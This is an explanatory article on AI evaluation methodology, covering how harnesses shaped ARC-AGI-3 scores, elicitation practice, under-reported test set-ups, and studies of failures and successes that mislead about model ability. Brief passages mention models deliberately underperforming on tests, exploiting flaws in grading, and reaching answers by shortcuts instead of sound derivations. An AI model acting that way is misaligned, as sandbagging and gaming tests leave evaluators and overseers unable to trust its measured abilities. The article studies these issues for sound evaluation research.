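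A larger reasoning budget didn't always make a run more expensive. In the Standard harness, the max run cost just over half as much as the medium one. The Provider Adapter's better memory also saved money. It used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness on the combinations of game and reasoning setting that both solved. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under the same policy, ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average. Small differences, such as the one between 98.4% and 99.9%, may therefore be noise, and it is hard to interpret the Standard harness scoring 18 points higher with no reasoning than with a little.

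### Comparing Astra with earlier models

OpenAI's launch announcement says that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Many news reports compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that it did so without mentioning the harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, so the comparison changes both the model and its memory. With the Standard harness for both, the gain is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

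OpenAI had already tested how much Sol's memory contributed to its low score, and reported the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The researchers built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

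The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares that 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 played different games in the official harness, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning setting. Opus 5 may also have been capable of much more, since Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that it reached 99.95% in the company's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, the official scores greatly exaggerate the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

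OpenAI thinks a test should resemble the way people use the model. It trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, and its products ChatGPT and Codex use both retained reasoning and compaction. Removing these features makes the test harder in a way that its customers don't experience. ARC Prize designed its harness to compare models under identical conditions, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with no more than that harness provides. Its report on Astra treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and promises to publish both results.

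François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had conceded part of OpenAI's case in July. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged that letting each developer use different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

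Tests of an earlier model show why Chollet's distinction matters. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness hand-built for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score depended on the designers' knowledge of the game. Astra's adapter supplies memory but, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, no knowledge of the games.

The 99.9% is therefore strong evidence that Astra's weights can work out unfamiliar games of this kind when the model's earlier reasoning stays available. It is also the better guide to how the model will perform in products with the same memory features. The 62.7% measures performance on a harder task, in which the model must also decide what to write down because it will lose everything else. As an estimate of the most the weights can do, 62.7% would be at least 37 points too low. Both harnesses carried information between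 moves, so neither score measures the weights alone.

The more tools a harness provides, the harder it is to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize says results from PRO-LONG reflect the model and its tools together. ARC Prize's human players could not run code, so comparing them with Astra in this harness would be unfair.

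### How the UK AI Security Institute runs an elicitation experiment

In the ARC-AGI-3 case, researchers learned how much the harness mattered only after a surprisingly low score. The UK AI Security Institute measures such effects deliberately, using a checklist that its evaluation researchers developed for all its teams. The teams establish a baseline, which is the model's performance in an ordinary set-up, and decide what kind of analysis to do. They run a small pilot study before the main experiment.

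Suppose researchers want to know whether a planning step helps a model with hacking exercises. If they have 100 exercises, they might use 70 to develop the new prompt and keep 30 for the final comparison. The checklist covers leakage between the two groups and differences in the kinds of exercises they contain. If the 70 were mostly about websites and the 30 mostly about encryption, a disappointing final result might only show that the planning step doesn't transfer from website exercises to encryption exercises.

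Both versions of the agent then attempt the same 30 exercises, with everything except the planning step held constant. Suppose the baseline solves 9 and the new version solves 15, including eight that the baseline failed, but fails two that the baseline solved. If the planning step made no difference, each of those ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The gain of 20 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. The same proportions across 300 exercises would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

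Researchers at the institute report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and shows how many techniques the researchers tried. If planning was the only one of fifteen ideas that helped, the evidence for it is weaker than if it was the only idea anyone tried.

The checklist also covers elicitation. Researchers find and fix glaring failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. The institute regards some of this work as reliant on intuition and still evolving, so two competent teams could reach different maximum scores for the same model.

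The right amount of elicitation depends on which users the test is meant to represent. Malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. A result that took specialists weeks of work is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model today. The institute thinks such a result may still indicate how models' abilities will develop.

### What published papers leave out

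Readers can allow for the effects of a test's set-up only if they know what it was. For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched an academic database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and classified 18,574 as evaluations. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

For 12,668 of these papers, the two researchers compared the model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind. That is about a third more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the next generation. The typical lag grew by about four points a year.

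The size of that gap depends heavily on estimated dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when testing took place, so the researchers estimated the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways, but this smaller figure is safer to quote.

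*Frontier Lag* identifies three causes of the gap between what a paper tested and what readers think it is about. The model may be old, it may be a cheaper version of one already available, or the paper may not describe the set-up. The last problem is widespread. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated anywhere in the full text whether that mode was on, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract.

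Many papers draw far broader conclusions than their tests support. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category. In its invented example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without a reasoning mode, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably conclude that no current system can diagnose patients.

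To illustrate how shortcomings in a set-up might compound, Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine of them, each preserving 90% of performance, would together leave 39%. This assumes that the losses are independent, and they note that they aren't. When they use published figures instead, about 12% remains, but four of the factors also involve a change of model, so that result doesn't measure the effect of set-ups alone.

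The audit shows that readers often lack the information they need to interpret a result. Because it didn't repeat any of the tests, it doesn't show how many of the conclusions would change with a better model or set-up.

### What a report needs to disclose

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item reporting checklist and wants journal editors and funders to enforce it. The evidence on how scores move suggests what any such list needs to include:

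- **The model:** its exact version, the date of the test, and the company that hosted it.
- **The prompt:** the full template and system prompt, and how many alternatives the testers tried on the same questions.
- **The harness:** its name and version, the tools it provided, and what it kept between steps.
- **The budget:** the reasoning setting, the temperature, the limits on tokens and time, and the cost.
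- **The scoring:** which tasks the testers ran, how many attempts the model had, how they combined the results, and whether they counted technical errors as failures.

Some organisations already publish much of this. Epoch AI states its evaluation software, temperature, prompting method and system prompt, and releases task definitions very close to the code it ran. ARC Prize publishes its model settings and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of the runs. It also promises an explanation whenever it leaves out a reasoning setting.

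Even when developers disclose their methods, their scores may not be comparable, because the methods change from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic has switched between averaging five and ten trials on GPQA. OpenAI reduced the number of attempts in its majority voting on the mathematics test AIME from 64 to 8. In a chart of SWE-bench Verified results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, only two of the models had comparable scores.

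When a test's configuration is fully disclosed, readers can interpret the score as a claim about the model in that configuration. To treat it as a claim about the model itself, they also need evidence that the result doesn't depend on the configuration, or that the set-up supplied nothing specific to the task. A test on unfamiliar tasks with a general-purpose harness may be enough to show that a model can do something. To show that it can't, evaluators need to document serious attempts to get a better result, including with different harnesses, tools and reasoning settings.

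People who reuse a score also need to report these details with it. ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness for every ARC-AGI-3 result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results may come from either harness. But the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column, without naming the harness for any of them.

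## Failures that do not show inability

Several well-known claims about what language models can't do rest on tests that the models failed. In each of the four disputes described here, other researchers replied that something in the test had caused the failure, and some ran new tests to check.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. They note that researchers routinely question a model's successes but rarely scrutinize its failures as closely. In their account, a capable model can fail in at least three ways.

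### Three kinds of obstacle

A test may contain an **auxiliary demand**, something it requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Such demands can be hard for a model even when people hardly notice them. Suppose a tester asks a model to say which of two sentences is better English by answering "1" or "2". The model has to interpret a question about grammar and follow the answer format, as well as prefer correct grammar. Millière and Rathkopf call this extra requirement a genuine demand because it lowers scores, and auxiliary because making explicit judgements about grammar differs from keeping track of it.

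A model may also fail a test because it has **too little computation** available. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation many times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars, and the missing word is the thing that was too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more.

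The last cause is **interference** between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock (9 + 7 makes 4 on a 12-hour dial). The network memorised its training examples and also developed a general method, but the memorised answers caused errors on new problems until further training removed them. A tester who saw only the early scores would have had no sign of the general method.

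A model can also fail because it refuses, because it deliberately underperforms, or because the grader is faulty, but those causes require different checks.

### Asking about grammar and measuring it

In 2023, some linguists concluded from prompting experiments that language models had a poor grasp of grammar. One group asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with unusual constructions, and Roni Katzir asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether the models knew more than their answers to such prompts showed.

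A tester can check a language model's grammar without asking it a question, because the model assigns a probability to any sentence. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, a tester can compare "Every child has studied" with "Every child have studied". The first two words contribute equally to both probabilities, so the comparison depends on the verb and what follows it. The model counts as correct if it gives the first sentence a higher probability. A model with no preference for correct grammar would be right about half the time.

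Hu and Levy used 735 such pairs, covering many points of English syntax. They tested three Flan-T5 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For each pair they compared the two probabilities and also asked the model about the sentences, using three differently worded prompts. In one version they showed the model both sentences and asked which was better, and in another they showed it one sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English.

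Comparing probabilities gave the best or nearly the best accuracy. When asked questions, models did better if they were shown both sentences rather than one, provided they scored above chance at all. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a poor result from asking is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule of grammar.

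In Hu and Levy's small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 scored about 60% when they compared probabilities and about 80% when they asked it directly. OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and they suggest that it did badly with isolated Chinese sentences but benefited from the additional Chinese text in the prompt. Comparing probabilities removes the demand to answer a question, but it can leave the model without context it needs.

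Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages, using 121,305 sentence pairs that test agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. They tested six families of open models. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. The averages weight every language equally, and guessing would score 50%.

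| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% |

A researcher who only asked the models would conclude that Llama 3 has learned little about agreement and that Gemma 4 has learned far more, but Llama 3 scores three points higher by the other method. The disadvantage of asking that Hu and Levy found is still large for some models, but it has almost disappeared for Qwen 3.5 and has reversed for Gemma 4, so no single method gives the best estimate for every model. Chen and Jumelet turned off the models' reasoning modes, so their results don't show how well the models could answer with reasoning turned on.

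Scores also differed greatly between languages. When Chen and Jumelet compared probabilities, post-trained models averaged 94.5% in the seven languages with the most text on the web and 62.5% in the 36 with the least. The low scores in those 36 languages give little sign of knowledge that asking the models might have hidden. But some of these scores understated what the models knew. When Chen and Jumelet put a short statement in the target language before each sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", the average over all languages rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, and languages with little text gained most.

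Chen and Jumelet also report that post-training damages grammatical competence. Gemma 4's score fell from 85.6% to 76.1% when they compared probabilities, but only from 84.4% to 82.3% when they asked the model. They scored the original model on plain sentences and the post-trained model on the same sentences inside its chat format, so both the weights and the format changed. Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from the format. Scoring both models in both formats would separate the two effects.

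### Practice for people, none for the models

Comparisons between people and models can go wrong when only one side gets help with the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences such as "The keys that the guard near the doors carries are rusty". The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "guard" and "doors" come in between, and putting one clause inside another can make the task harder. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences like these better than language models did.

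Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback on their answers, while the models had received the sentences with no explanation of the task. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, as a rough equivalent of the people's training, the models did as well as the people or better. They also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen, although there are no human scores for comparison.

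The examples may have taught the models the construction as well as the task. This doesn't affect the comparison with people, whose training could also have taught them both, but it leaves open whether the models had the ability beforehand. A tester could find out by using examples with no nested clauses. If these raised the scores just as much, the models would have needed only to learn what the task was.

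The original result was a fair measure of how models complete such sentences without context, but treating it as a comparison of grammatical ability between models and people was a mistake.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. If ABC becomes ABE, the last letter has moved forward two places in the alphabet, so MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including this one.

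Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models the same kind of problem with the alphabet in a different order. For example, if the new alphabet begins G, T, K, A, W, P and GTK becomes GTW, then TKA should become TKP, because the last letter again moves forward two places. The models did worse with the shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy, since someone who understood the problem could apply the same rule to any sequence.

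Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the shuffled version also requires counting. The model has to find a letter in an unfamiliar list and count on from it, and models did this badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep count, but counting takes them less effort because they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf conclude only that this difference could explain the gap.

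A tester could check Webb and colleagues' explanation by making the counting easier, either by numbering the letters in the prompt (G1, T2, K3 and so on) or by giving the model a small program that returns the letter two places after any other. The model would still have to work out that the rule is to move the last letter on two places. If its score returned to the level it reached with the ordinary alphabet, counting was the obstacle. The tester could also ask the model which letter comes two places after K. If the model answered such questions reliably but still failed the analogies, that would count against the explanation.

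Even if Webb and colleagues are right, Lewis and Mitchell's result is useful to anyone who wants such a model to handle unfamiliar sequences without tools, because the model would fail at them whatever the reason.

### Apple's puzzles

The most publicised of these disputes began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. Every model did well on small puzzles and failed almost completely beyond a certain size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving ability, and newspapers reported the paper as a warning about the limits of AI reasoning.

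In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, because the solver has to move the upper *n* − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the number of moves. The models had to write out every move.

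Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Critics, including Alex Lawsen, objected that the larger puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. The table below estimates the output needed, assuming 10 tokens per move. The last column counts the full list of moves twice, because the prompt told the models to write it out while exploring solutions and again in the final answer.

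| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

With 13 disks, a single list needs about 82,000 tokens, so failure was guaranteed. With 12, there was room for one list but not two. Apple's revised version of the paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

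But the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse well before that limit, at seven or eight disks, where two full lists would use at most 8% of the budget. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around the 40th of 255, roughly 400 tokens into the list. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less working as the puzzles got harder, so they weren't running out of space.

A subtler version of the objection is that a model may give up on a long answer even when it has room for one. If so, asking for a few moves at a time should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with puzzles of three to ten disks, ten times each. Every prompt gave the current position and asked for the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model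 taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

Shojaee and colleagues tested other explanations. They put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so ignorance of the method was not the main problem. They also ran the model DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to check whether random sampling was introducing mistakes. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

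Small errors can still accumulate when random sampling is turned off, because a model's most likely token can also be wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has a 73% chance of completing 31 moves but only an 8% chance of completing 255. At 99.9% per move, it would have a 77% chance of completing 255. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, but they could make a score collapse completely even if the model kept some of the skill.

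The Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence that these models couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves. Giving them more space, shorter steps or a supplied method didn't fix the problem. The results are weaker evidence about planning, since the models also failed when they had nothing to plan.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately gave the models no tools. They argue that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting a model run one would reveal nothing about its reasoning. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Withholding tools makes sense for studying how well models reason unaided, but not for finding out whether a model with a code interpreter can solve the puzzles.

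### Crossings that nobody could make

Apple made a more basic mistake with another puzzle, River Crossing, by including versions that have no solution. In the puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain, *N* pairs can cross in a boat with *k* seats only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, so the limit was five pairs, but some of the tests had six or more.

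Those puzzles had no valid answer, so failing them was not evidence of inability. Apple's revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion stands because most of the models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable and takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs, and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

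Gemini's success with 100 pairs didn't require much searching, because a four-seat boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. The result does show that Gemini could write out a long sequence of correct moves, so its trouble with eight disks wasn't caused by length alone.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models in Apple's study all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and neither paper gives a reason to treat eight disks as a limit for current models. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models can now manage long sequences of actions. But those games show the result of every move, while a model writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution has to keep track of the disks itself. Finding out how newer models do would require running the solvable puzzles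 again with them.

### Changing one prerequisite at a time

The most informative replies in these disputes changed a suspected obstacle and kept the rest of the task the same. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues at Google (2026) turn this approach into a general method, which they call causal decomposition, for models that handle images and video as well as text.

Suppose a model gives the wrong total for the dice in a photograph. It may have misread the dice or added the numbers wrongly. The tester can check by putting the correct readings in the prompt. If the model now gives the right total, the original problem was reading the dice. If the total is still wrong, at least part of the problem is the addition.

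Hu and colleagues divided ten tasks into 46 subtasks and mapped how the subtasks depended on each other. Human annotators wrote more than 33,000 new questions about them. The researchers then tested 12 models on each subtask under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the subtasks it depends on, and with wrong answers to those subtasks. They call the three scores natural, intrinsic and resilience capability, though each measures performance under particular conditions.

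The table shows average accuracy for four kinds of subtask. The last column is the gain from correct prerequisites divided by the share of questions the models got wrong without help.

| Kind of subtask | No help | Correct prerequisites | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

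Reasoning may not be the models' main weakness, even though they did worst on the cognitive subtasks without help. More than half of their errors on those subtasks disappeared when the prompt supplied the correct earlier steps. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remained, so these weaknesses seem more basic. With the earlier steps supplied, the four strongest models all scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on cognitive subtasks, so much of the difference in their ordinary scores came from earlier steps.

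The method can also identify which prerequisite matters most. Let *u* be the success rate on the final question without help, and *s* the rate when the tester supplies one prerequisite. The share of failures that this prerequisite repairs is

(*s* − *u*) / (1 − *u*).

In one task, supplying the answer to a single subtask raised accuracy on the final question from 0.27 to 0.65, which fixed 52% of the failures (0.38 / 0.73). Models did worst on a different subtask when each was tested separately. Across the tasks, supplying the single most helpful prerequisite gave 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. On tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the one with the lowest score gave only 36% of the full gain, compared with 76% for the most helpful one.

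Hu and colleagues also supply every prerequisite, then withhold one and measure what share of the successes disappears. Supplying a prerequisite alone can fix many failures even if withholding it from the full set causes few, because the others make up for its absence. This pattern was common among the strongest models, and a tester who only withheld prerequisites would miss it.

The wrong answers, which serve as a control, lowered the scores of all 12 models on perception and spatial subtasks but, surprisingly, raised the scores of 10 models on cognitive ones. Even wrong answers may show a model how to break a problem down, so part of the gain from correct answers may come from the structure of the prompt. It can't be the largest part, since wrong answers never raised a model's accuracy by more than 12 points, while correct ones raised it by 22 to 37 points on cognitive subtasks. The control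 is also imperfect because the researchers sometimes drew correct answers on the image, for example as a box around an object, but gave wrong answers only as text.

Even then, the remaining errors don't prove that a model lacks the ability. The method removes only the obstacles the researchers mapped, so the model could still be failing because of the answer format or too little time to reason. The tester also has to ensure that a supplied prerequisite doesn't give away the answer, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating single words.

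### Whether any failure can be excused

If a tester can blame every failure on some obstacle, no result could count against the claim that a model is capable. Katzir avoids this problem by rejecting all such excuses for language models. When models fail, he writes, "it is their competence that is at fault". As Hu and Levy report, he argues that a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but that a model's probabilities are fixed by its weights and the preceding text.

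Katzir is right that the same model gives the same probabilities for the same input, but a tester can change the input or the amount of computation. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their mistakes when given worked examples or room to reason, and Huginn-0125 produced the right word when it ran for more steps. If a model succeeds after such a change, with the same weights and without being given the answer, its original failure was poor evidence of inability.

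An explanation of why a failure does not show inability is acceptable as long as it could be proved wrong. Whoever offers it should state in advance which change will restore success, and that change has to remove the obstacle without supplying the ability. Ideally, they also name a similar change that will not help, which is the role the wrong prerequisites were meant to play. The explanation that models gave up on the Tower of Hanoi because the answer was too long met this standard. If it were right, asking for a few moves at a time should have helped, but this did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. A claim that this model could solve eight disks would now need a different explanation for the failure and a different test.

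Testers also have to decide what the ability includes before they see the results. If the claim is that a model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing out every move, long and accurate execution is part of the ability, and losing track of the disks is a real failure. If the claim is only that the model knows the method, writing out 255 moves is an auxiliary demand, and a better test would ask for a description of the method or a short program. Switching to the second claim after the model fails a test of the first does not show that the first was true.

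Each change that fails to make the model succeed should somewhat lower confidence that it is capable. Suppose a tester starts out 50% confident and tries three changes, each with a 40% chance of producing success if the model is capable and no chance if it isn't. A capable model would fail all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. After three failures, the probability that the model is capable is 0.22 / (0.22 + 1), or 18%. This assumes that the changes address separate obstacles. Three rewordings of the same prompt would probably fail together, so they would provide little more evidence than one.

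## Successes that do not show ability

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may follow a rule of thumb that happens to suit the questions, remember the answers from training, or exploit a flaw in the grading. In a red-team test, the person steering the model may have done the hard part of the task. Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence requirement excludes such passes, but a tester can apply it only after finding out how the model got its answers.

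### Rules that suit the questions

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines the best-known case, BERT, an early language model that owed much of its success on a reasoning test to three crude rules. In the test, MNLI, a model must decide whether a second statement follows from a first. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by accepting any second statement whose words all appear in the first. Training on MNLI encourages this word-matching, because 2,158 of its training examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. The other two rules are narrower versions of this one.

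| Accept a conclusion if | First statement | Conclusion wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| all its words appear in the first statement | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| its words appear there in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| it is a complete clause of the first statement | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

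McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new items, called HANS. The rules give the right answer on half of them and the wrong answer on the other half. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS it was almost perfect where the rules worked and far below the 50% expected from guessing where they didn't. When an item swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT scored 0%. If the sentences had been too hard for BERT, it would probably have guessed and got about half right. Getting nearly all of them wrong suggests that it was consistently applying the wrong rule.

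To check whether the items were unfair, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample to people. Online workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the conclusion followed, so they weren't relying on the rules.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples built from the HANS templates, and it did very well on HANS. Its score on MNLI, the original benchmark, rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so that score was of little use for telling a model that followed the rules from one that had largely stopped following them.

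The retrained BERT might have succeeded by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers left some templates out of the extra training. BERT handled some of the missing kinds of sentence but scored 0% on one kind of passive, so it had learned exceptions to the rules more than a general method.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

A model trained on much of the web may recite a memorized solution instead of working one out. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) collected 25 classic riddles and logic puzzles and wrote 149 variants, changing the constraints or numbers so that the familiar answer was wrong.

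The old puzzle about a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage illustrates the method. In the usual version, the farmer's boat has room for only one of them, and getting everything across takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough. A model that still answers seven is probably reciting the answer to the usual version.

The best of the eleven models tested came close to perfect on the original puzzles. Scores fell sharply on the variants, where models often confidently repeated the well-known solution. Qwen 2.5 7B did best of the five open models, solving at most 74 of the 149 variants. The commercial models date from October 2024 to May 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

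The drop in scores on the altered puzzles shows that success on the originals was weak evidence of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the models couldn't solve the variants. A model may take an altered puzzle for a misprint of the famous one and answer that one instead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompts asking for structured thinking reliably raised scores on the variants, though not to the level of the originals. A tester could prevent this mistake by keeping a variant's logic and giving it an unfamiliar story.

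### Right answers without a derivation

A model's written working on a difficult problem may reveal a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was supposed to test with guessing, numerical search or a half-remembered formula. They didn't count a method as a shortcut just because it was unusual. For example, trying every case is legitimate if the solution shows that it has covered them all.

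Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, and the researchers used these labels to develop a panel of three AI judges that labelled the rest. The table gives results for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of those reached by a shortcut | Correct without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
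| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest ordinary score but drops to third when only sound solutions count. Part of Gemini's advantage may come from the judging. No model judged its own work, so a solution by Gemini counted as a shortcut only if both remaining judges agreed, while for GPT-5.5 two judges out of three were enough.

These rates are better treated as rough estimates than as lower bounds, which is what Ren and colleagues call them. They reason that the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. But when shortcuts are rare, there are many more sound solutions to flag by mistake. The panel can't wrongly flag 17% of sound solutions everywhere, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. Where those error rates do hold, though, it would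 overstate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%, and seven of the eleven models had measured rates below that.

Ren and colleagues also gave three of the strongest models a prompt that banned shortcuts and let the models say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of the prompt, correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers with sound working fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The researchers infer that the models mostly couldn't have derived the answers they had reached by shortcuts, because otherwise the ban should have raised the share of correct answers with sound working.

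The ban also discouraged honest work, which weakens this inference. In physics, one version of the prompt reduced the share of answers that were both correct and sound from 26.7% to 20.9%, so some models gave up on problems they could solve. On contest mathematics of medium difficulty, another version raised the share of such answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes used a shortcut when they could have done the derivation.

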